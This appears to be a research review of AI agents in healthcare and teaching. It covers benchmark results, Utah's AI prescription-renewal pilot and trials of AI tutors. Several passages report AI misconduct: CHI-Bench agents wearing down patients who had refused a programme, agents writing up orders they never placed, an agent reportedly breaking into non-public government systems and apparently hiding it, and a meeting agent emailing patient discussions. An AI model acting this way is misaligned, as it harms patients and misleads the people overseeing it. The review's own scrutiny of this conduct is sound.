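Scores depended heavily on how an agent saw and operated the website. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the test, lists Opus 4.6 at 14.8% with the researchers' own basic software and 36.3% with Anthropic's computer-use tools. The model reached 51.9% with the basic software when given a labelled list of each page's buttons and fields instead of a picture. Step-by-step instructions for each task raised some agents above 90%.

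The models can therefore perform most of the individual actions but can't reliably work out which ones a case needs. Step-by-step instructions provide that information, but a clinic that had to write them for every patient would save little work. Real insurers' websites also seldom have such tidy labels.

Training may help more. After practising on 100 of the tasks, an open model called Qwen 3.5 completed 40% of the other 35, a gain of 23 percentage points. The model practised on the same four websites it was tested on, so it might gain less on an unfamiliar one. Several of the researchers work for Kinetic Systems, and the trained model is named after the company.

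Agents have similar trouble with doctors' work. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 tasks in a simulated patient record. Most involve one action, such as looking up a lab result, and the models tested are now out of date. Some of the same researchers then made a harder test, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), with 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agents work on anonymised records and need about 27 tool calls per task.

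In one example on the project website of Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, a patient's body makes too little of the hormone cortisol. The patient reports worsening tiredness and unstable blood pressure, and asks whether the current dose of replacement hormone is right. The agent must find the dose and recent test results, and recognise that 15 mg a day is at the low end of the normal range. It must then propose a specific new dose, refer the patient to a heart specialist, plan what to do if the symptoms don't improve, and write all this up. Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checks.

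GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks on one attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Opus 4.6 came next, with 31.7% and 18%. Both models seldom reached a wrong medical conclusion. More often, they got most of the way to the right one but left out something the scoring required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

When the agents failed to act correctly, they had usually described an order in their notes but never placed it. This could be dangerous in a real clinic. For example, the next doctor would read that the patient had been referred to a heart specialist, while the patient waited for an appointment nobody had requested.

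### Scores for newer models

Stronger models have come out since these tests, but their scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

| Test | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| HealthAdminBench | Claude Opus 4.6, 36.3% | April 2026 |
| CHI-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6, 28.0% | May 2026 |
| PhysicianBench | GPT-5.5, 46.3% | May 2026 |
| HealthAdminBench, run by Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, both 51.9% | June 2026 |
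| HealthAgentBench | Claude Opus 5.5, 57.3% | 2026 (paper first posted in June) |

Anthropic's June result is much higher than April's, but most of the difference probably came from the setup rather than better models. Anthropic used its own version of the test and gave its agents a guide to each website. The older Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2% in the same version. Opus 4.8 also graded the written answers, including its own.

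The newest models have been tested on a different benchmark, *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developed at Microsoft Research. With one attempt per task, Opus 5.5 completed 43 of the 75 tasks (57.3%), while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 38 (50.7%). The tasks include correcting X-ray reports, finding tumours on tissue slides and searching hospital databases for errors. The agents did particularly badly at interpreting CT and MRI scans. These models would probably beat the May results on CHI-Bench, but we can't estimate by how much from these scores, because none of the tasks involves getting an insurer's approval.

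### Better than doctors at diagnosis

Results on diagnosis are much stronger. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The evaluation also considers what those tests cost, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues note. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, in which MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through such cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians were right 47% of the time.

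The hard cases may make the system look better than it is, since generalists would normally send such patients to a specialist. This is less of a concern for the emergency cases, where the system still led by 33 percentage points.

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Jakob Kather's team, describes a second system, MIRA, which the reviewers knew as AIDOC. MIRA works inside a simulated patient record. It interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, lists medicines and admits the patient to hospital. In the first draft, the team tested MIRA on 574 real emergency cases covering eight conditions, such as appendicitis and pneumonia, and reported that its diagnoses were more accurate than those of six doctors.

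*Nature* published the reviewers' reports, which show how such comparisons can go wrong. The reviewers' clearest objection was to the comparison of medicines. The draft reported that the system matched 94.6% of the medicines patients were already taking, while the doctors matched 5.1%. But the system had instructions to list every drug, whereas the doctors could write "continue home meds", as they might in a real hospital, and the scoring counted that as no matches. The gap is therefore almost no evidence of who would have prescribed better.

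The scores for procedures had a similar problem. The system requested 52.8% of the relevant procedures and the doctors 37.0%, but there was no penalty for requesting unnecessary ones, so a system that requested every procedure would have scored very well. None of the main measures covered dangerous drug combinations or doses too high for a patient's kidneys.

The reviewers also questioned the comparison with doctors. Four of the six doctors were still in training, and none was a board-certified emergency physician. The researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was unclear, and everyone left in the data had been ill enough to be admitted. One reviewer thought the exercise suited an AI agent better than a human, because doctors don't normally do all their work through a patient record. Language models from the same family as the system did most of the grading, and the draft reported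 a human check only for the diagnosis grades.

These objections were to the first draft, and the researchers had a chance to respond and revise it before publication. The objections undermine the treatment scores much more than the diagnosis result. But choosing correctly among a few conditions when every patient has one of them is easier than working in an emergency department, where many patients have something else or nothing serious.

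### Why both results can be true

MAI-DxO gave the right answer in 83% of the hard cases. GPT-5.4 got almost the same share of subtasks right in HealthAdminBench, but it had to get every subtask right to complete a task, which partly explains the difference in their results.

The two kinds of work are also hard for different reasons. A rare disease is difficult for a doctor who has never seen it, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of medical writing. A trained clerk can easily follow an insurer's rules for shoulder surgery, but the rules differ between insurers and change over time, so an agent has to look them up. In CHI-Bench, agents often didn't. This may be why people and AI systems do well on different tests. The doctors got 36% of the hard diagnoses right, while the one healthcare worker who tried CHI-Bench completed 13 of 15 tasks.

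In a diagnosis test, the agent also gets an answer when it asks a question, even if only that no result is available. Much of what makes office work difficult is getting information from people who haven't sent it, remembering it, and entering it in another system an hour later.

Finally, a diagnosis test ends when the agent names the disease. In PhysicianBench, the agent also has to place the order, and the models sometimes made the right decision without carrying it out. The man with the torn rotator cuff had a correct diagnosis from the start and needed only a completed form to have the operation. Good results on diagnosis are therefore weak evidence that an agent can manage a patient's care. It is equally hard to conclude from bad results on paperwork that an agent's medical advice is poor.

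### What a failed task would mean for a patient

The best configuration failed 72% of attempts on CHI-Bench, but a failure does not necessarily mean harm to the patient. An agent deciding a case for an insurer must cite the policy section behind each judgement. If it approves the right treatment but omits a citation, it fails the task, even though the patient would still get the treatment. Refusing the same treatment also counts as one failure. The researchers classify failures by cause rather than by effect on the patient, so the published scores don't show how many would have led to a wrongful denial, a delay or only a paperwork error.

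In some tasks, it isn't clear that failing is bad. Fifteen of the 25 care-management patients start by refusing to join the programme. In one attempt, an agent running GPT-5.4 called Arun Desai, a simulated patient with kidney failure and diabetes, who said that he was doing fine and that every programme added paperwork. The agent kept describing the programme in new ways until he agreed. Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure because, under the handbook's rules, the agent should have accepted his refusal and told him how to get back in touch.

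But under their scoring rules, an agent that accepts the refusal also fails. It passes only if it persuades the patient to agree without pressuring them. An agent that did what the researchers recommend for Desai would therefore get no credit, so the low pass rate for patients who refuse (4.4%) is hard to interpret. Leaving out care management barely changes the overall result, though, as the best average score on the other two jobs is about 31%.

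The pressure itself is a serious problem. In 337 simulated attempts, an agent wore down a patient who had said no. In a real record, this would look like a success because the patient had enrolled and completed the assessment. People who are ill, lonely or used to doing what the hospital says may find it especially hard to keep refusing. A supervisor who checked only the number of enrolments would reward the agent for pressuring them.

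The use of AI graders is another reason to doubt the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 graded CHI-Bench, and the top three configurations all used Claude models. When the researchers regraded three configurations with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. Claude may have been too generous to a model from its own family, but one comparison isn't enough to show that. A healthcare worker who checked nine of Opus 4.6's attempts agreed with Claude's overall verdict on eight. Claude had passed seven of the nine, and the worker passed six. The choice of grader could change which agent comes first, but under either grader the best agents failed more than two-thirds of the time.

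In HealthAdminBench, human checks agreed with the AI grader on 93.3% of a sample of 60 subtasks. Whole-task results may be less reliable, because a language model grades several parts of many tasks, and one wrong grade can change a task's result.

The evidence comparing agents with people is even weaker. CHI-Bench's human score of 87% comes from one worker on 15 tasks, so the true success rate for similar workers could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Even the bottom of that range is twice the best agent's score. The main results of HealthAdminBench and PhysicianBench include no human score. This matters most for PhysicianBench, because busy doctors also forget to write down monitoring plans. GPT-5.5's score of 46.3% would look quite good if doctors passed only half of the tasks under the same scoring, but dangerous if they passed 90%.

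Simulations can also make the work too easy. Bedi and colleagues left out security codes, sessions that time out and websites that change their layout, all of which real clerks deal with. They also kept the insurers' rules fixed. A clinic that bought an agent because of a high score could see it fail the first time an insurer redesigned a form.

All three office and clinical tests measure agents working alone, but a clinic would probably have someone check at least part of their work. How much that would help depends on the kind of mistake. Anyone who opened the shoulder surgery request would see that the form was blank. But a doctor who read a well-written note saying the patient needed to see a heart specialist would have to check another part of the record to discover that there was no referral.

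## What has happened when AI acted on real patients?

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors. This is the best-documented case of an AI agent making treatment decisions for real patients. But the results so far come from a phase in which a doctor had to approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy, so they are better evidence of how well the agent advises doctors than of what would happen if it acted alone.

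### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs that the agent can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days if the patient already has a prescription. Most are for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list also includes contraceptives, blood thinners and two drugs for dementia, so some of the patients the agent interviews may have failing memories. It leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. The agent can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

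A patient creates an account, reads a notice that she is dealing with AI, and proves her identity through an outside service. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose, checks that the name on the label matches hers, and searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, allergies, new illnesses or any lab tests she was due for. If her answers fit medical guidelines, the agent approves the renewal and sends it to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

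The agent must pass a case to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a different dose, the facts conflict or the case looks complicated. The patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that this doctor works for Doctronic's own telehealth service. But if the agent can't confirm who the patient is or read her label, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support, so someone who has thrown away the bottle may get no further.

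This is a much narrower job than those in the simulations, where agents had to work out for themselves which steps a case needed. The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

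In phase three, a patient could finish a 30-day supply before a doctor reviewed her renewal, and most renewals would get no review.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must report in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Utah did set pass marks for Legion, a company running a later renewal pilot. Doctors must agree with its system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

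Doctronic was still in phase one in July 2026, when ABC News reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written seven months into the partnership, also puts it in phase one. The article describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, far below the 100% in the agreement. The 10% figure may be a mistake, or the plan may have changed, since Utah's AI office can amend it in writing.

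The agreement was for one year from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### What the 91% and the 97% measure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Press reports give two figures for how often doctors agreed with its recommendations, 91% and 97%, and both are correct.

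The 91% is the share of recommended renewals that the first doctor approved. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then looked at those cases. The 97% is the share in which at least one of the two doctors thought that renewal was appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly like this:

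| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| Agent recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Agent recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| Agent escalates, doctor thinks it was right to | 193 |
| Agent escalates, doctor thinks it was too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure favors the agent because second doctors saw only the cases that the first doctor had questioned, so their opinions could raise the score but never lower it. If they had also checked the approved cases and questioned one in twenty of those, only about 86% of the agent's recommendations would have satisfied both doctors. The 91% figure is a better estimate of how often one doctor would agree with the agent. Both 91% and 97% would fall short of Legion's 98%, if Utah measures agreement the same way in both pilots.

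The second doctor agreed with the agent in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so some of the 9% must reflect differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best that any system or doctor could score on these cases, and Legion's target may be very hard to reach.

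A more serious limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. They could tell whether its conclusion followed from the patient's answers, but often couldn't tell whether it had missed something. Surescripts records which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but doesn't reliably show blood pressure, lab results, new diagnoses or hospital notes.

Suppose a woman faints and the hospital tells her to stop taking her blood pressure pills. Her old prescription may still look active in Surescripts, and she still has the bottle to photograph. If she forgets to mention the hospital visit, the agent could recommend renewal and the reviewing doctor could agree, which would count as a success in the pilot.

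Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, because doctors thought 31% of its escalations were too cautious. Utah's AI office said it was in no rush for that. Tuning could help people who would otherwise wait for a doctor, but the 91% agreement was measured on the more cautious version, so Doctronic would need to measure it again.

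### How much harm could the sample have missed?

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one was meant to cover 250 patients and hadn't ended, so 250 requests is a reasonable guess. The true number could be higher because some patients renewed more than one drug.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. That rules out only a fairly high rate of harm. If a share p of renewals caused serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n renewals would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a value of p as implausible if this chance is below 5%, so rates up to roughly 3/n can't be ruled out.

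With 250 requests, the agent would have recommended about 180 renewals. Even if none of them caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.7%. If the rate were 1%, there would be a 16% chance of seeing no serious harm in 180 renewals.

| Renewals without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 180 (72% of 250 requests) | 1 in 60 |
| 900 (72% of 1,250 requests) | 1 in 300 |
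| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The second row shows roughly where the pilot would be at the end of phase two, assuming one request per patient. Doctors would then stop checking most renewals, even though the agent might still be making one dangerous renewal in every 300. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would affect more than 300 patients.

These figures overstate the agent's safety because a doctor could stop a bad renewal during phase one, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the agent and the doctor together. The cases where they disagreed are better evidence about the agent. Doctronic rated the risk in those cases on a published scale, and none of those it had reported by the third month was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate". The same calculation then applies to dangerous recommendations instead of actual harm, but only if the doctors would have recognised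 the danger from the agent's notes.

Those doctors worked for Doctronic, which benefits if its agent does well. They questioned one recommendation in eleven, so they weren't approving everything. Their reviews are decent evidence that the agent doesn't often suggest something every doctor would reject, but much weaker evidence on borderline cases, where a doctor might give her employer's product the benefit of the doubt.

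Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, objected in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, according to Fierce Healthcare and the slides, which also list Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group. Neither source gives results. Having outside doctors reread the same conversations would remove the conflict of interest, but they would lack the same information. To find out whether the renewals were safe, someone would have to check the patients' full medical records or track what happened to the patients.

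### The medical board asks Utah to stop

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories said they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend years on the wrong treatment.

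The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that the pilot already met the standard of care because medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch and a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and it offered to review the data with the board. The reply gave a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did little to justify phase three, when most patients would receive the kind of renewal the board objected to. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made a similar point about human review becoming "episodic rather than continuous".

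The state's earlier vetting had also missed some risks. Its experts had removed several drugs from Doctronic's list before launch, but kept flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns publicly, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide. The memo also proposed that the agent ask about signs of bleeding before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel and, if a patient reported any, refer them to a doctor. Patients taking these drugs would also need up-to-date lab results and regular visits to a doctor. Yet the memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, which seems inconsistent with requiring lab results for these three.

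According to the slides, the state has removed one drug, which they do not name, and clarified the process for others. The changes suggest the board would have been useful before the launch. Utah has since set up a joint working group with the board, and the slides include a request for its help assessing about 40 new proposals.

The memo also examined whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. The Office admits that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. Its main defence is that ordinary care is often no better informed. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of renewal requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The comparison is fair for patients whose renewals would otherwise get only a hurried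 review, but less convincing for someone whose own doctor would notice that her kidneys were getting worse. Mello adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks.

The Office rejected a strict requirement in favour of one that patients can decline. It worried about excluding people with no regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But the strict option would also have accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, so many of these people could still have used the service. Requiring one appointment seems reasonable for someone taking a blood thinner, even though the service would have lost patients who couldn't or wouldn't attend.

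The pilot's potential benefits are large but still unmeasured. The Office cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Some of those people forget their medicine, can't afford it or choose not to take it, and quicker renewals wouldn't help most of them. After three months, the Office had heard praise for the service's 24-hour availability and range of languages, but it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

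The dispute also exposed a problem with Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for harm from renewals. The slides list clearer liability terms among the pilot's changes.

### Medicare's trial, and agents without approval

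Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65, is testing AI in its coverage decisions. Its WISeR pilot is designed to run in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031 and applies to treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Private companies use AI to help screen prior authorization requests, and a clinician must confirm any refusal. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money that their refusals save.

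To find out whether such a trial works, Medicare would need to have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. It can't judge the trial by savings alone, because refusing a necessary operation saves as much as refusing a useless one. It also can't rely on successful appeals if very few patients appeal, which was also the weakness of the 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit.

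Unlike Utah and Medicare, which know which systems they are testing, hospitals may not know which agents are running on their networks. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. In it, 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department, and 28% of organisations already had agents in regular use. Imprivata benefits when hospitals worry about security. The 72% is also a share of officials and covers AI tools that aren't agents, so it doesn't show how many unapproved agents there are.

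In at least one well-described incident, in 2024, an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The agent should never have been in the meeting, but it otherwise worked more or less as such products are supposed to, so a check on its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

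Bettelheim also describes an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia in 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it broke into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the national health programme, and appeared to try to hide what it had done. Neither case involved a treatment decision, but an agent with access to a patient's record could also change a doctor's orders.

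### Why harms go uncounted

Doctronic must tell the state about any bad outcome from a renewal, but only if the company learns of it. A patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner will probably go to an emergency department, where staff may never ask who renewed her prescription. Her pharmacist knows from the label that an AI system renewed it, but may never hear about the bleed.

Even if someone makes the connection, a single case proves little, because blood thinners also cause bleeding in patients whose doctors prescribed them correctly. Suppose that 2% of patients have a serious bleed each year when doctors handle their renewals, and 3% when an agent does. Among 200 patients, there would be about six bleeds a year with the agent and four with doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting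 the difference. Phases one and two of the pilot cover 1,250 patients in total, and most of them probably don't take blood thinners.

Harm from excessive caution is even harder to see. A patient whose request gets stuck may run out of pills, and if she later has a stroke, it will look like the result of her high blood pressure.

ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, extended its error-reporting network in August 2026 so that healthcare providers can report AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports can reveal unexpected failures, such as an agent that repeatedly misreads one kind of pill label, and warn other clinics. But like any count of reported incidents, they can't show how often an agent causes harm, and the person reporting has to suspect that AI was involved.

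Utah could measure the rate more directly, because it can require Doctronic to identify every renewal its agent handles. With patients' consent, researchers could compare hospital admissions and missed doses after these renewals with those among similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. The comparison would be most useful if it began before phase three, while doctors were still checking every renewal.

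## How well do agents teach, grade and run courses?

Researchers have mostly used invented students to test agents that run parts of a course. The trials with real students tested AI tutors, which usually do little more than talk, mark answers or choose the next exercise. *Addressing the Reality Gap* (Fournier and Łodzikowski, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to choose their own next step, and few of the systems now in schools can do that. Essay-scoring programs and software that scans pupils' messages for signs of self-harm aren't agents, although both can lead to consequential actions.

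### Two pupils with the same score

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TeachArena, probably the broadest test of teaching by AI, with 354 tasks. In 117 of them, a model reads evidence about learners and decides what a teacher should do. In another 100, it tutors a simulated learner over several turns. Only the other 137 test the model as an agent, by having it carry out a teacher's request in a simulated learning management system (LMS).

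One judgement task describes pupils who finish the same algebra session with 3 out of 10 but need different help, so a model that used only the score would miss the difference. Leo has slowed to 71 seconds a question, has failed the same problem five times, and changes nothing after opening a hint. He is stuck and needs someone to guide him. Tom is working above his level, uses hints without prompting, has corrected himself three times, and previously scored 0 out of 10 on the same questions. He needs the teacher to keep the work at the same difficulty, because easier work would interrupt his progress.

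In another task, the right answer is to give Avery more support and Blair less, even though Avery scored 5 out of 6 on a check after the exercise and Blair scored 3. During the exercise, Avery had failed the two hardest steps just as the tutor's help ran out. Blair had succeeded at every step, but the tutor kept giving nearly complete help, so Blair never practised alone.

In the tutoring tasks, a language model (Qwen3-Max) plays a learner with an assigned profile, such as an anxious high achiever or someone who has lost interest. The tutor sees only the conversation, not the profile. It earns most credit for reasoning that the learner produces without being told it. If the tutor has just revealed the whole answer, the learner's apparent mastery earns a fifth of the usual credit.

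For example, an anxious statistics student asks whether a positive medical test means she has a 99% chance of being ill. The disease affects 1% of people, and the test detects 99% of cases but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 99 ill people and 495 healthy people would test positive, so her chance is 99 in 594, or one in six. One tutor calmed her down and got her to count the cases herself. She reached the right number, but the tutor lost marks because it explained what the result meant before she could work that out.

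The simulated LMS contains 126 invented learners and 1,058 quiz attempts. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Judgement | Tutoring | LMS work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.930 | 0.773 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.5-pro | 0.916 | 0.739 | 0.693 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.916 | 0.717 | 0.659 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.867 | 0.769 | 0.477 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.901 | 0.761 | 0.395 |
| Average of all 17 models | 0.893 | 0.747 | 0.549 |

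The scoring gives partial credit, so the top LMS score of 0.704 doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 completed 70% of the tasks. The columns also use different scoring rules, so the fall in scores from left to right is weak evidence for the gap Chen and colleagues see between knowing how to teach and doing it. The changes in ranking are more informative. GPT-5.5 came fourth in LMS work and sixteenth in tutoring, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came twelfth in LMS work and second in tutoring. A school that picked a model for its tutoring could find that it handles the gradebook badly.

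### Good material in the wrong place

Agents often produced something that looked finished but didn't do what the teacher had asked. In one task, an economics lecturer wants to help a class struggling with supply and demand. The agent has to identify the weak topics from 120 attempts at an old midterm, revise the week 5 slides, write a short quiz on the same topics, and only then tell the class. The learning management system also contains a newer quiz that is easier to find but covers other topics.

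GPT-5.5 did all of this. GLM-5.1 wrote plausible economics material but left the week 5 slides unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the right slides but left out some of the figures or diagrams they needed. Chen and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so they don't show how common each failure is. In a real course, a lecturer who skimmed GLM-5.1's new material would see nothing wrong with it, and the students would open the old slides.

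Mistakes in messages could do more harm. In another task, the agent must contact every student with a grade below 50 or attendance below 40%. Three students qualify, and a fourth, with a grade of 50.4, doesn't. The agent should send each of the three a private message about her own record, send their adviser the full details, and send the class a general message that names no one. If it sent everyone the same text, it could irreversibly reveal to the whole class who is failing.

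The 17 models averaged 0.519 on the 20 communication tasks and 0.526 on the 17 grading and feedback tasks. They averaged 0.321 on the six longest workflows, compared with 0.559 on all the others. Six tasks are too few to show that length caused the lower scores, but 15 of the 17 models did worst on them.

The learners and the LMS were simulated, and most of the subjects were scientific or mathematical. The scores don't come from repeated runs, so they can't show whether an agent that updated a gradebook correctly once would do so every week. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. The test included several Qwen models, but none ranked in the top four.

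### Learners who just want the answer

One type of simulated learner in TeachArena is cooperative and talkative but keeps asking for shortcuts or for confirmation of an answer. Real pupils with homework due may do the same. Fifteen of the 17 models tutored this type of learner worst. The gap is modest (0.702, compared with 0.757 for the other five types) but probably not due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models are too helpful. Developers train general assistants to resolve requests quickly, but a tutor sometimes has to hold back the answer.

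In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this kind of harm in maths, physics and chemistry. In their example, a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A good tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation to check. Replying "No, x = 5" and showing the working would be correct and clear, but would leave the pupil with nothing to do.

The researchers defined 11 categories of harm, including weakening pupils' reasoning and encouraging them to trust AI too much. They used 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. In each conversation, the pupil starts with a genuine problem and gradually pushes the tutor towards one kind of bad teaching. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each reply was harmful.

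Averaged over all the models and categories, the harm rate was about 6 percentage points higher in long conversations than in single exchanges for physics and chemistry, and 11 points higher for maths. The paper's most striking figure, a rise from 17.7% to 77.8%, is for only one of the 11 categories, which covers excessive trust in the AI, loss of independence and emotional attachment. False or misleading content, another category, fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, so the tutors got their facts right more often even though their overall harm rate rose.

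Ten of the eleven models were open models from 2023 and 2024, which are very old by current standards. The exception, GPT-5-mini, was much safer than the others in single exchanges but lost most of that advantage in long ones. Its average harm rate over the 11 physics categories rose from about 34% to 74%. A school that tested a tutor with a few separate questions could therefore greatly overestimate how safe it is.

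These rates don't show how often a tutor harms pupils in ordinary lessons, because the researchers wrote the questions to provoke bad teaching and discarded those that seemed too safe. The short and long tests also used different questions, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole increase. The researchers seem to have written the pupil's messages in advance, so the pupil would have kept pushing for the answer even after a reply that would have changed a real child's mind.

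### What happened to real students

The best-known trial of an ordinary chatbot in schools gave students at a Turkish high school access to GPT-4. Tremolada, in *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*, reports that access raised students' maths performance by about 48%, but that they did 17% worse once it was removed. Another group used a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers. That group did even better during practice and largely avoided the later loss.

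Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI. The AI group did better on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and somewhat better a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. More diligent students may be more likely to use AI as a tutor, so how students used it may not explain the whole difference.

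Tutors built for teaching have done better. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, which helps English pupils practise written answers for GCSE science. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi tested a Google model with maths pupils. A third trial, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combined a chatbot with a program that chose each student's next Python exercise. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) studied Maths-Whizz, which adapts the level and order of maths exercises for younger children.

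| Tutor | Students | Human involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medly | 929 pupils aged 13–15, of whom 644 took the final test | Teachers set a half-hour activity each week | 0.33 standard deviations above pupils who revised on their own |
| LearnLM | 165 pupils aged 13–15 | A tutor approved or rewrote every message | 66.2% solved the first problem on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone |
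| Python tutor | 770 high-school students | No extra work for teachers | Exam scores 0.15 standard deviations higher |
| Maths-Whizz | Pupils aged 6–10 in 63 primary schools | Added to normal lessons, with reports for teachers | One extra month's progress |

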